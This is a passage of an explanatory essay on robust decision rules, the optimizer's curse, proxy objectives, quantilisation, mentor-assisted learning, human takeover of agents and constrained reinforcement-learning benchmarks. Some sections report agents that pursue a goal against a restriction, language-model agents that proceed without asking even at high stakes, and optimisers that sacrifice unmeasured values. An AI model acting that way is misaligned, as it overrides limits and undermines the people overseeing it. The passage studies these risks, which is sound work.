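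Minimising the largest regret selects B. For any *R* in the range, B's certainty equivalent is within 2.75 of the best available, while A's could fall short by 3.8. The weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the firm could also rent out its business for a sure 3.5. That option would be better than both plans at *R* = 30 and would raise B's largest regret to 3.92. A's would stay at 3.81, and the sure option's would be 3.90. The rule would now choose A, although the board would have learned nothing new about how A compares with B.

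Averaging certainty equivalents also selects B, but it requires a probability for each possible *R*, which a board with no settled view cannot provide. If the only candidates are 30 and 120, B has the higher average unless the board gives 30 a weight above 58 per cent. Averaging expected utilities instead brings back the problem of scale. With equal weights on the two candidates and the utility function −exp(−*x*/*R*), the average is higher for A. Multiplying each function by its own *R* changes no owner's ranking of any gamble, yet it makes the average higher for B. Dubra and colleagues construct an Aumann utility function by adding up scaled members of the set, so such a sum can preserve every ranking the stakeholder has. But sums with other weights also preserve those rankings, and they can rank A and B differently.

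The system could also discard C and refer the choice between A and B to a person. This respects what the board has left undecided, but the person may be no better informed than the system, and frequent referrals lose the speed that motivated delegation. A series of case-by-case decisions can also leave the firm with a plan worse than one it gave up. Suppose a manager switches from A to B because neither is clearly better, and later switches from B to a version of A whose mean is 3.5 instead of 4, for the same reason. The firm now has a plan that is worse than A for every *R*. To prevent this, the system has to record the options the firm has given up and exclude any plan that is worse than one of them for every *R*.

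The regret rule seems the best of these for a temporary choice, because it also puts an upper limit on the value of further information. By following B without asking anything more, the firm loses at most 2.75 a year in certainty equivalent. The referral isn't worth making if finding out more about *R* would cost more than that, but if a short question would be enough, the system should ask it.

### Choosing the next question

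The system can settle the firm's choice by asking the directors one question, whether they would accept a coin toss that wins 44 or loses 22. By the rule of thumb, they would accept only if *R* is above about 44, in which case B is best; otherwise A is best. A question about the middle of the range, at *R* = 75, would settle the choice only if they accepted. The directors are most likely to answer wrongly when *R* is close to 44, where choosing the wrong option also loses least. At *R* = 40, choosing B instead of A loses only 0.56.

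Most methods aim to learn the whole utility function, which is useful if the system will face many different decisions. In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) ask the stakeholder to choose between a sure amount and a gamble between the best and worst results. An older method picks the sure amount at random, whereas theirs picks the amount whose utility is most uncertain, then sets the gamble's probability so that either answer halves the uncertainty at that point.

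Suppose results run from 0 to 100, with utilities of 0 and 1 at the ends. The stakeholder is risk-averse, and the slope of the utility function is never more than four times its average. The utility of 25 could then be anything from 0.25 to 1, a wider range than for any other result. The first question is therefore whether the stakeholder prefers a sure 25 or a 62.5 per cent chance of 100. If the stakeholder takes the gamble, the utility of 25 is at most 0.625. The widest range is now at 40, where utility could be anything from 0.4 to 1, so the next choice is between a sure 40 and a 70 per cent chance of 100.

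Chen and colleagues prove that, under moderate conditions, these questions eventually identify the true function. They know of no such guarantee for the earlier methods they compare. In their numerical tests, the new method shrank the preference set much faster than two random methods and a geometric one. It also did better in a simulated robo-adviser, a program that selects portfolios for clients, though they call those results preliminary.

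The geometric approach has an advantage when the shape of the utility function is unknown. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, describe a utility function by how much it rises between successive amounts. Each possible function is a point in a many-sided region, and each answer cuts off part of that region. They choose questions that cut across the region's longest direction, and they add any new amounts in the questions to the description. In their tests, the method was effective, particularly without prior knowledge of the function's shape or its steepest slope.

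This difference matters for ruin because Arzac's utility function, which drops by a fixed amount at the disaster level, has no limit on its slope there and is not risk-averse around that level. A method that assumes a smooth, risk-averse function would therefore exclude the preference of an owner who regards ruin as a special kind of loss. Chen and colleagues extend their method to functions that are risk-seeking for losses, but a sudden drop would still violate a limit on slope. Both methods also assume that all the stakeholder's answers come from one fixed utility function, but people are less consistent than that.

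Questioning usually ends before only one function is left in the preference set, so the worst-case choice may still be too cautious. Zhang and colleagues take a central function from the set as their best estimate and use weights to limit how far the worst case may depart from it. In their portfolio tests, this struck a balance between protection and excess caution.

In the example, if the central estimate is *R* = 60, moving both ends of the range halfway towards it gives 45 to 90, and the worst-case choice becomes B. If the ends move less than 46 per cent of the way, the choice is still A. The adjustment can therefore correct excess caution, but somebody has to choose its size, and in this case that choice decides between the plans just as *R* would have.

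Choosing questions to suit the decision at hand, as with the coin toss at 44, may be more efficient. *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects* (Wu, Haskell and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Vayanos and others that chooses questions this way for options with several attributes, under both the worst-case and the regret criterion. But a question that helps in choosing between A and B may help little with next year's plans.

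### Owners who disagree

Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, represent a group without a consensus by a single set of preferences and evaluate each option by the preference in that set that rates it lowest. Similarly, Wu and colleagues suggest asking all of a company's senior managers to choose between pairs of options, then computing the most conservative estimate of the group's preferences.

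The same mathematics applies to a group as to one undecided person, but the justification is different. One person's set contains guesses about a single preference, most of them wrong, while every preference in a group's set is actually held by someone, so ignoring it means overruling that person.

If a cautious owner has *R* = 30 and a bold owner has *R* = 300, the worst-case certainty equivalent selects A, the cautious owner's favourite. It would still select A if ninety-nine more bold owners joined the firm, because the rule ignores how many owners hold each preference. The regret rule selects B, which costs the cautious owner 2.75 and the bold owner 1.9 compared with their favourites. Averaging certainty equivalents across owners takes their numbers into account, so it selects B with one owner of each kind and C with nineteen bold owners for every cautious one.

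All of these rules treat one owner's unit of certainty equivalent as equal to another's, a judgement about fairness that the owners may not share. The rules also give owners reasons to misstate their preferences. If the cautious owner claimed an *R* of 20 instead of 30 under the regret rule, B's largest regret would rise to 7.1, just above A's 7.0, and the firm would switch to A. An organisation therefore needs to agree on how it will combine preferences before it collects them, and preferably before anyone knows which plans are available.

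### Plans that the system later abandons

In a problem with several stages, a system that optimizes for the worst case may choose a policy now and reject part of it later. A policy is time consistent if the later decisions it prescribes still look best when the system reaches them. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2021) shows when time consistency can fail.

Suppose the market is equally likely to rise or fall, and the preference set contains one cautious and one bold utility function. After a rise, the system can choose a specialised plan or a compromise. After a fall, only one plan is available.

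| Situation and plan | Cautious utility | Bold utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rise, specialised plan | 10 | 0 |
| Rise, compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Fall, only plan | 0 | 10 |

Before the market moves, a policy that uses the specialised plan after a rise has an expected utility of 5 under both functions. A policy that uses the compromise instead has expected utilities of 2 and 7, so its worst case is 2. The system therefore selects the policy with the specialised plan. But once the market has risen, the specialised plan has a worst case of 0 and the compromise has a worst case of 4, so the system switches to the compromise.

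The reversal occurs because the fall offsets the specialised plan's weakness under the bold function, and a rise removes that offset. An organisation that had signed contracts based on the original policy would then have a system that would no longer follow it.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under moderate conditions, the problem disappears if the utility function may differ from state to state and the preference set does not link the states. The worst case can then combine the bold function after a rise with the cautious one after a fall. In the example, the worst-case expected utility is 0 for the policy with the specialised plan, compared with 2 for the compromise, so the system chooses the compromise from the start. It can also solve the problem one stage at a time, working backwards from the last. In their preliminary tests on investment and consumption, the version with state-dependent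 utilities performed better overall.

State-dependent utilities make sense when preferences change with circumstances. Liu and colleagues give the example of mask-wearing, which people valued far more at the height of the COVID-19 epidemic than in normal times. But if the board has one stable preference that it hasn't stated, the method protects against a combination of preferences that no director holds. The firm can avoid that extra caution by keeping one utility function for all states and committing to the original policy, but the system must then follow instructions that it would reject if it applied its worst-case rule at the later stage.

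## What optimisation does to an objective that is slightly wrong

The rules for choosing among plans A, B and C assumed that each plan's mean and standard deviation were known and that the objective covered everything the firm cares about. In practice, the reward may omit something that matters, such as the firm's reputation. The estimates may be noisy, so that a plan with a mean of 5 appears to have a mean of 10. Or the constraint may measure the wrong danger, such as by limiting trading losses when the firm is more likely to fail by losing its licence. Engineers usually use "misspecification" only for an omission from the reward, but any of these errors can ruin the firm. A more thorough search makes them all more dangerous because it is more likely to find the plans with the largest errors.

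### Why the winning plan disappoints

Suppose a system compares 100 plans that each truly earn 5 a year on average. Its estimates of those averages have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The highest of 100 normal draws is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan with the highest estimate will appear to earn about 17.5. A firm that adopts it will earn 5 a year on average and will have turned down plan B, which really earns 10.

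Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It requires neither normal errors nor equally good plans. Let *V*ᵢ be the estimate for plan *i* and μᵢ its true mean. If *w* is the plan with the highest estimate and *b* is the plan with the highest true mean, then *V*_w is at least *V*_b, and so

$$E[V_w]\ \ge\ E[V_b]\ =\ \mu_b\ \ge\ E[\mu_w].$$

On average, the winner's estimate is therefore at least as high as its true mean, and usually higher, although no single estimate is biased.

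The expected disappointment is smaller when some plans really are better, because the best plan is then chosen more often. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation of three plans, which showed that the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they first reported. When the plans' true values are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the best plan is chosen 73 per cent of the time.

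Overestimating a plan's mean also makes the plan look safer. In the table, every plan has a true mean of 5 and a known standard deviation of 25. The estimated chance of ruin is calculated from the winning plan's average estimated mean.

| Plans compared | Winner's estimated mean | Estimated chance of ruin | True chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 12.7 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
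| 100 | 17.5 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 21.2 | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A firm with a 1 per cent limit should reject all these plans, but if it compares ten of them, it will usually accept one.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to pull each estimate towards what is typical of such plans. If true means vary around *m*₀ with standard deviation τ, and the estimates have errors with standard deviation σ, the best guess for a plan with estimate *V* (assuming normal distributions) is

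$$m_0+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m_0).$$

When *m*₀, τ and σ all equal 5, an estimate of 17.5 becomes 11.25. If the plans do not differ, τ is zero and every estimate becomes 5.

The adjustment can also change which plan ranks first if some estimates are noisier than others. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you*, an essay about comparing charities, points out that an uncertain option can rank above a better one because its error is larger. Suppose one plan has an estimate of 16 with an error of 10, and another has an estimate of 12 with an error of 2.5. With *m*₀ and τ still at 5, the adjusted figures are 7.2 and 10.6, so the second plan is the better choice.

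The firm needs values for *m*₀ and τ. When it has many similar plans, it can estimate both from those plans, using the hierarchical Bayesian models that *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) discusses. These models help little with a plan unlike anything the firm has tried, which is the kind of plan a wide search turns up.

### A limit that lets through underestimated risks

The same selection effect applies to constraints. Suppose 100 plans each have a mean of 10 and a true standard deviation of 30, which gives each a 2.3 per cent chance of ruin. The system estimates each standard deviation from about fifty years of results, with a typical error of 3. A plan passes the 1 per cent limit on the chance of ruin if its estimated standard deviation is below 25.8. About eight of the 100 plans pass, and they are the ones whose risk the system has underestimated most. With only ten years of results, about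 a third would pass.

Adding safe plans to the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system can also choose from 100 plans with a mean of 8, a standard deviation of 20 and a 0.2 per cent chance of ruin. Nearly all of them pass, but the system maximises the mean, so it picks one of the eight risky plans that passed by mistake. Risky plans often have higher means, so a maximiser tends to choose them whenever the limit fails to exclude them.

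A simulation can mislead the system in the same way if ruin is rare and the system can only count how often it happens. Of 100 plans with a 2 per cent yearly chance of ruin, about 36 will survive fifty simulated years. For a single plan, 300 years without ruin are reasonable evidence that the yearly chance is below 1 per cent, because a plan with a 1 per cent chance would last that long only 5 per cent of the time. But if the firm tests 100 plans with a 1 per cent chance, about five will last that long. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting any of them at 5 per cent, the firm would need about 760 years without ruin for each plan.

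Choosing a plan first and then running only that plan for 300 new simulated years takes less computation. If the plan fails and the firm tests its second choice, then its third, the selection effect gradually returns.

New data can expose a noisy estimate but not a danger that nobody measures. If the simulated world has no regulator, the simulation will never show that a plan puts the licence at risk, however long it runs. Leaving out the regulator is more like omitting something from the reward than like adding noise.

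### When the objective omits something

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when it is harmful to optimise a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that only partly agrees with what people want. In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only *J* < *L* of them. True utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. Because the attributes draw on shared resources, a state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound, and all three functions are continuous.

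If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, *x* and *y*, which for the firm could be profit and resilience to shocks. True utility is *x* + *y*, and a state is feasible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The best state has both attributes at 3.32, for a utility of 6.6. A system that maximises only *x* lowers *y* as far as possible.

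| Lower bound of *y* | Final *x* | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.7 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 |

The last 90 units of resilience buy almost no profit, but the system gives them up anyway because they cost it nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this result. Its condition is that, for every utility level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact (closed and bounded) set, where feasibility ignores the lower bounds. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, which can result from diminishing returns to each attribute. The condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, optimisation can make utility arbitrarily low. That is, for any *u*, optimisation ends with utility no higher than *u* if the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

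Compactness has this effect because it guarantees a state with the highest proxy value in the set of feasible states whose utility is at least *u*. From that state, the system can slightly reduce an attribute the proxy omits and raise one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so its utility must be below *u*. A system that fully maximises the proxy reaches a proxy value at least as high, so it also ends with utility below *u*.

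Neth finds the compactness condition too weak to guarantee harm, because a lower bound may stop the process early. With a lower bound of 0 in the example, the firm's utility rises from 4 to 4.25 if both attributes start at 2, but falls from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. An owner who thinks nothing could be worse than ruin has such a function, so the theorem does not cover that owner.

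Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, suits ruin better. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Suppose the proxy omits resilience, the firm has some resilience today, and having none means closure. Closure is worse than carrying on, so the condition holds whatever the exact utility function is. If the system optimises the proxy until the optimisation converges, the firm closes.

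The same reasoning applies to a constraint that measures the wrong danger. If the firm limits only trading losses, money spent on keeping its licence neither raises the reward nor helps meet the limit, so the system can increase its reward by spending that money elsewhere.

These results describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes to get there, and the basic model contains no chance events. The NeurIPS reviewers' summary for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also records a concern that the theorem may not apply to current real-world settings. The theorem matters most for a system with many possible actions, since a firm limited to plans A, B and C has few ways to trade resilience for profit.

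### Changing the proxy along the way

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider making the system leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility. But the system would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, and they expect this to be hard to achieve reliably.

Their other remedy is for a person to update the proxy as the world changes. The person compares attributes by sensitivity, the gain in utility per unit of resource spent on each. In Neth's example, if *x* is 3 and *y* is 1, a unit of resource spent on resilience adds four times as much utility as one spent on profit, so the proxy should now reward resilience.

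Even this fails against the worst imaginable system, which could destroy a lot of resilience for a tiny gain in profit before the person reacts. The only safe instruction to such a system is to switch off at once. If the system wastes nothing and the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, small steps improve true utility, but the person must update the proxy before the system has moved far. If the remedies are combined, so that the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes at each stage and the system keeps all others fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state, provided utility is concave and the cost function is convex.

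Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, when they used a proxy because they couldn't measure these things. He more modestly suggests that people stop optimising when things get worse, which only requires them to notice the direction of change. Stopping in time is realistic when harm builds up visibly, but a firm that is losing resilience may report rising profits until a shock closes it, when it is too late to stop. Another approach, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer intended.

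### Sampling from trusted actions

A different response is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called quantilisation. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with a system that is told to win money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash.

The method starts from a trusted distribution *D* over actions, such as the choices that experienced managers make. The system ranks those actions by its own objective, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random in proportion to *D*. If *q* is 10 per cent, it picks from the tenth of the managers' choices that score highest on the objective.

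Restricting the choice to a share *q* multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. If *Q* is the resulting distribution and *h*(*a*) ≥ 0 is the harm from action *a*, then

$$E_Q[h]=\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\ \le\ \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,E_D[h].$$

The bound holds even if nobody knows what *h* is. It covers both harms that the objective omits and harms that it measures badly, which makes it attractive when the designer can't list what might go wrong. The drawback is that the system can never find a good action that the managers would never take.

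The bound is much less useful if the trusted distribution already carries some risk of ruin. The table shows the highest yearly chance of ruin that the bound allows when the system makes one choice a year.

| Managers' own chance of ruin | *q* = 50% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.8% | 1.6% | 8% | 80% |

If the managers run the same 0.8 per cent risk as plan B, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 per cent requires a *q* of at least 80 per cent. The system then barely optimises, because it discards only the worst fifth of the managers' choices.

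Actual risk may be well below the bound, but a bad objective can raise it almost to the bound. Suppose the managers choose plan D, which sells catastrophe cover, one time in a hundred, and otherwise choose plan A or B. Plan D ranks first, with a mean of 14.5, so a system with *q* at 1 per cent always chooses it.

To keep the guarantee over a whole year of repeated decisions, the system has to sample complete policies. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise, notes that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible states, so searching through them soon becomes impractical. The system could sample each action separately instead, but then the possible increases in each action's probability multiply. If a disaster takes three actions, each of which managers choose independently 1 per cent of the time, its probability under the managers is one in a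 million. With *q* at 10 per cent, each action can become ten times as likely, so the probability of the disaster can rise to one in a thousand.

SatisfIA's approach gives the agent a target for the expected total instead of a quantity to maximise. Its researchers prove that an agent with a correct model of the world can hit any target between the lowest and highest achievable values. But a target alone does not limit the chance of ruin. The firm could reach an expected 10 with plan B, or with a lottery that picks plan C 55 per cent of the time and plan A otherwise. The lottery has a 5.3 per cent chance of ruin, compared with 0.8 per cent for B. In SatisfIA's example of the same problem, an agent told to restore the average global temperature might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Because more than one plan can meet a target, the project applies separate safety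 criteria to choose among them, but someone still has to write those criteria well.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

All these methods fix the system's behaviour in advance, whereas a person could tell it what to do when it meets something unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often it would need to ask. In each of *T* rounds, an agent observes a situation *x* and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product

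$$\mu_1\times\mu_2\times\cdots\times\mu_T.$$

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

Many learning methods guarantee only that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. That is not enough here, because even small risks compound over many rounds.

The agent never observes its payoffs, so it needs a way to learn from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Reusing that action loses at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

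This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor questions in an ever smaller share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor never would. In their construction, situations are points on a line divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is correct, and knowing which one gives no information about the next section.

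Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and an *L* of 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action adds an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds is about one in 77,000.

The result changes if the mentor follows a policy from a class that is learnable in the usual sense. An example is a mentor who refuses every contract above some fixed size, as long as the contract sizes the agent meets are not concentrated on a few chosen values. The agent then asks the mentor questions at random moments to learn which policy in the class fits the mentor's answers, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It also asks whenever it proposes an action that the mentor has not shown it in any similar situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.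 As *T* grows, both regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero.

How quickly this happens depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on regret is *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and the bound on questions is *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). For *T* = 1,000,000 rounds and one dimension, these are 0.01 and 100,000 questions. But a firm's situation rarely fits into one dimension, and with ten the bounds are 0.52 and about 720,000 questions. The guarantee is then of little use over a million rounds, though these are upper bounds and an agent might do much better in practice.

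The first paper covers only safety, which an agent might achieve by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards and allows each action to change later situations permanently. In one example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The agent cannot find out which is which by experiment without risking permanently low reward. Some earlier theories would count an agent that chose wrongly as a success, because they judge its later actions only by what is still possible.

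Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. Under similar assumptions, they prove that the average shortfall and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question both go to zero. An early catastrophe would forfeit reward in nearly every round, so the agent's extra probability of one, relative to the mentor, must also go to zero. Being able to ask the mentor avoids the obstacle in the survival bandit problem, where an agent near ruin had to learn by trial alone.

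However, the agent inherits the mentor's own risk. If the firm's managers run plan B with a reserve that the owners restore each year, an agent that matches them perfectly still has about a 15 per cent chance of ruin over twenty years. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the system at all if no mentor is almost perfectly safe. The theorems also concern an algorithm designed to ask, but the language-model agents in the experiments on incomplete instructions asked few questions, and high stakes hardly changed how often they went ahead.

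### When to take control back

If an agent doesn't recognise when it needs help, its supervisor has to judge that instead. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this decision for a long task such as a software project. A human costs more than the agent but makes fewer errors, and every handover has a cost. The supervisor decides when to switch between them and how much effort to put into checking.

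The model's main assumption is that errors come in clusters, because an agent may build on its own earlier mistake. It represents this with a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. If each error directly triggers 0.8 more on average, the average cluster has 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 errors. If checking halves that number to 0.4, the average cluster shrinks to about 1.7. A recent error is therefore a reason to take back control even if the project still looks healthy.

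Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help to predict later ones in records of 163 coding sessions and of 950 runs of tasks in which a goal conflicted with a restriction. In both sets, a model with incident history predicted new data better than a similar model without it. They call the analysis exploratory because the error labels in the coding sessions were provisional and they had tried other specifications first. Better prediction doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a hard task could produce both.

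In simulations, a policy that learned when to switch control between the human and the agent scored higher than leaving either in charge throughout. Keeping the human in charge throughout gave the best final quality but had the highest cost. These results depend on the assumptions that checking reduces the spread of errors and that the supervisor sees incidents promptly.

In the model, past incidents make new ones more frequent but never larger, which is a more serious limitation for an organisation that fears ruin. A supervisor who sees a run of small errors can expect more of them, but plan D may make a profit every year until the year it loses 5,000. Yan and colleagues treat restricted permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence, and leave only the remaining decisions to the supervisor.

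## Simulation experiments with agents trained under constraints

A supervisor might wait decades to see plan D's bad year, but researchers can simulate thousands of years and count an agent's disasters. Most of these experiments use small robots instead of firms and test whether training under a constraint produces a policy that satisfies it.

### Staying within a limit during training

The multiplier method increases the penalty only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent may break the limit repeatedly while it learns. That is unacceptable for a robot arm learning in a real factory, an example from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted every policy during training, as well as the final one, to stay within the limit.

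Their method, CPO, changes the policy in small steps. From episodes under the current policy π_k, it estimates the advantage *A*(*s*, *a*), which is the extra reward to expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* instead of its usual choice. It also estimates *A*_C, the same quantity for cost. The new policy π then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ E[A(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{E[A_C(s,a)]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad \bar D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

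Here *J*_C(π_k) is the current policy's expected total cost, *d* is its limit, and *D̄* measures how much the current and new policies' action probabilities differ. The estimates come from states that the current policy visits, so they are reliable only if the new policy stays close to it.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

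where ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which one action from the new policy changes the expected future cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this guarantee as keeping training safe, but the permitted overshoot can be enormous. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the guarantee then excludes nothing. The better evidence for CPO is experimental. Achiam and colleagues used it to train neural networks with thousands of parameters to move simulated robots, and they report that it enforced the constraints.

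*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without running into hazards. OpenAI, quoted by Packt Hub, argued that constraints let designers pick outcomes and leave algorithms to work out the trade-offs.

The usual limit in Safety Gym is an average cost of 25 per episode. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot can meet the limit while being unsafe 2.5 per cent of the time. That rate may be tolerable for collisions with obstacles, but not for ruin. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) used a limit of 0 on the box-pushing tasks.

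Ray and colleagues found that simple multiplier methods kept costs closer to the limit than CPO did, despite CPO's theoretical guarantee. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, also ranks multiplier methods as the safest, followed by CPO and its relatives. But the multiplier methods earned only mediocre rewards with legged robots and struggled to learn the task at all with robot arms.

### Why the ranking depends on the limit

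Multiplier methods also tend to swing around the limit, as in the firm's example, where the rising and falling multiplier sometimes brought back plan C. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), an updated version of the benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian, a common multiplier method, swung more than CPO. A PID controller reduces the swings by adjusting the multiplier according to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. Fewer episodes were strongly unsafe with this controller.

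Both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have trouble with strict limits. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares them with a shield, which blocks unsafe actions. The comparison uses a relaxed limit of 0.5 because both methods seemed to struggle at lower values. Even at 0.5, neither converged within a million steps in four of the six environments. In the other two, CPO reached roughly the best policy, but much more slowly than the shielded agent, and PPO-Lagrangian did not converge. These results are averages of only three training runs, and shielding requires some way to identify unsafe actions.

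Sampling noise is one likely reason for the difficulty. Suppose ruin has a cost of 1, the limit on expected cost per episode is 0.01, and a policy meets it exactly. A batch of 100 episodes will contain no ruin 37 per cent of the time and at least two ruins 26 per cent of the time. After a batch with no ruin, the multiplier method lowers the penalty for ruin, even though the policy is already at the limit. Good performance at a limit of 25 is therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform at a limit of 0.01.

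### Treating a violation as a possible end

In the survival method of Milosevic and colleagues, an episode continues after a violation of size *c* with probability

$$\alpha=e^{-\lambda c}.$$

Training then replaces the reward *r* with α*r* and the discount factor γ with γα. With λ = 0.2, a violation of size 1 gives α = 0.82, so the agent loses 18 per cent of that step's reward and of everything it would earn afterwards. If it commits such a violation at every step, its effective horizon shrinks from about 100 steps to about 5. The simulated robot keeps moving, because the episode ends only in the calculation.

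Multiplying the reward by α deters violations only if rewards are positive. If the reward is negative, this shrinks the loss, so the agent could benefit from a violation, much as an agent with limited liability benefits from stopping at zero. Milosevic and colleagues assume non-negative rewards in the theory and add a small constant to the reward in Safety Gymnasium, where rewards can be negative.

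The two versions tested, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, build on different standard training algorithms. The main application is walking, with simulated human bodies that have 18, 22 or 90 muscles. The reward is 1 minus muscular effort. Violations include walking too slowly or too fast, hitting the ground with a force of more than 1.3 times body weight, and straining the joints.

VT-MPO's best gait matched human walking about as well as the best gait from an existing method that keeps adjusting the weight on effort. VT-MPO scored 75.9 per cent against the existing method's 75.8 on the simplest body, and 62.9 against 64.6 on the most complex. On the most complex body, VT-MPO reached its best score after 21 million training steps and the existing method after 90 million, but Milosevic and colleagues caution against treating this as a measure of learning speed. They chose the limits by searching extensively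 for those that gave the most human-like gait.

Training the 22-muscle body for survival alone did not raise its estimated probability of survival, which was 0.683, compared with 0.691 for the full objective. Survival here means that the imaginary process continues to a random end time, so these figures do not mean that about 30 per cent of walks ended in a fall. Under the full objective, episodes lasted an average of 922 steps out of a possible 1,000. The agent's own learned estimate of the survival probability was only 0.598. That error was on the cautious side, but an error of nine percentage points in either direction would make a 1 per cent limit on ruin meaningless.

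The comparison with other constrained methods covers eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and a million training steps. Ant is a walking task, and in CarButton a car-like robot has to press buttons. CPO and C-TRPO change the policy in small steps, and MPO-PID uses a PID controller to set a multiplier.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Ant: reward | Ant: cost | CarButton: reward | CarButton: cost |
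|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-MPO | 6 of 8 | 829 | 1.3 | 15.5 | 303 |
| AS-SAC | 5 of 8 | 2,779 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 311 |
| CPO | 6 of 8 | 1,522 | 20.0 | −0.8 | 41 |
| C-TRPO | 5 of 8 | 1,634 | 22.3 | −0.5 | 32 |
| MPO-PID | 2 of 8 | 543 | 33.7 | 0.5 | 62 |
| MPO, no constraint | 2 of 8 | 1,136 | 254 | 26.0 | 250 |

At least one of the new methods met the limit on six tasks, and on five of those a new method also earned the highest reward of any method that met it. But the new methods did not meet the limit more often than CPO, and they exceeded it by much more when they failed. In CarButton, both new methods had a higher average cost than unconstrained MPO. With three million steps, AS-SAC reduced its cost there to 4, but its reward was −1.6, so it had become safe without learning the task.

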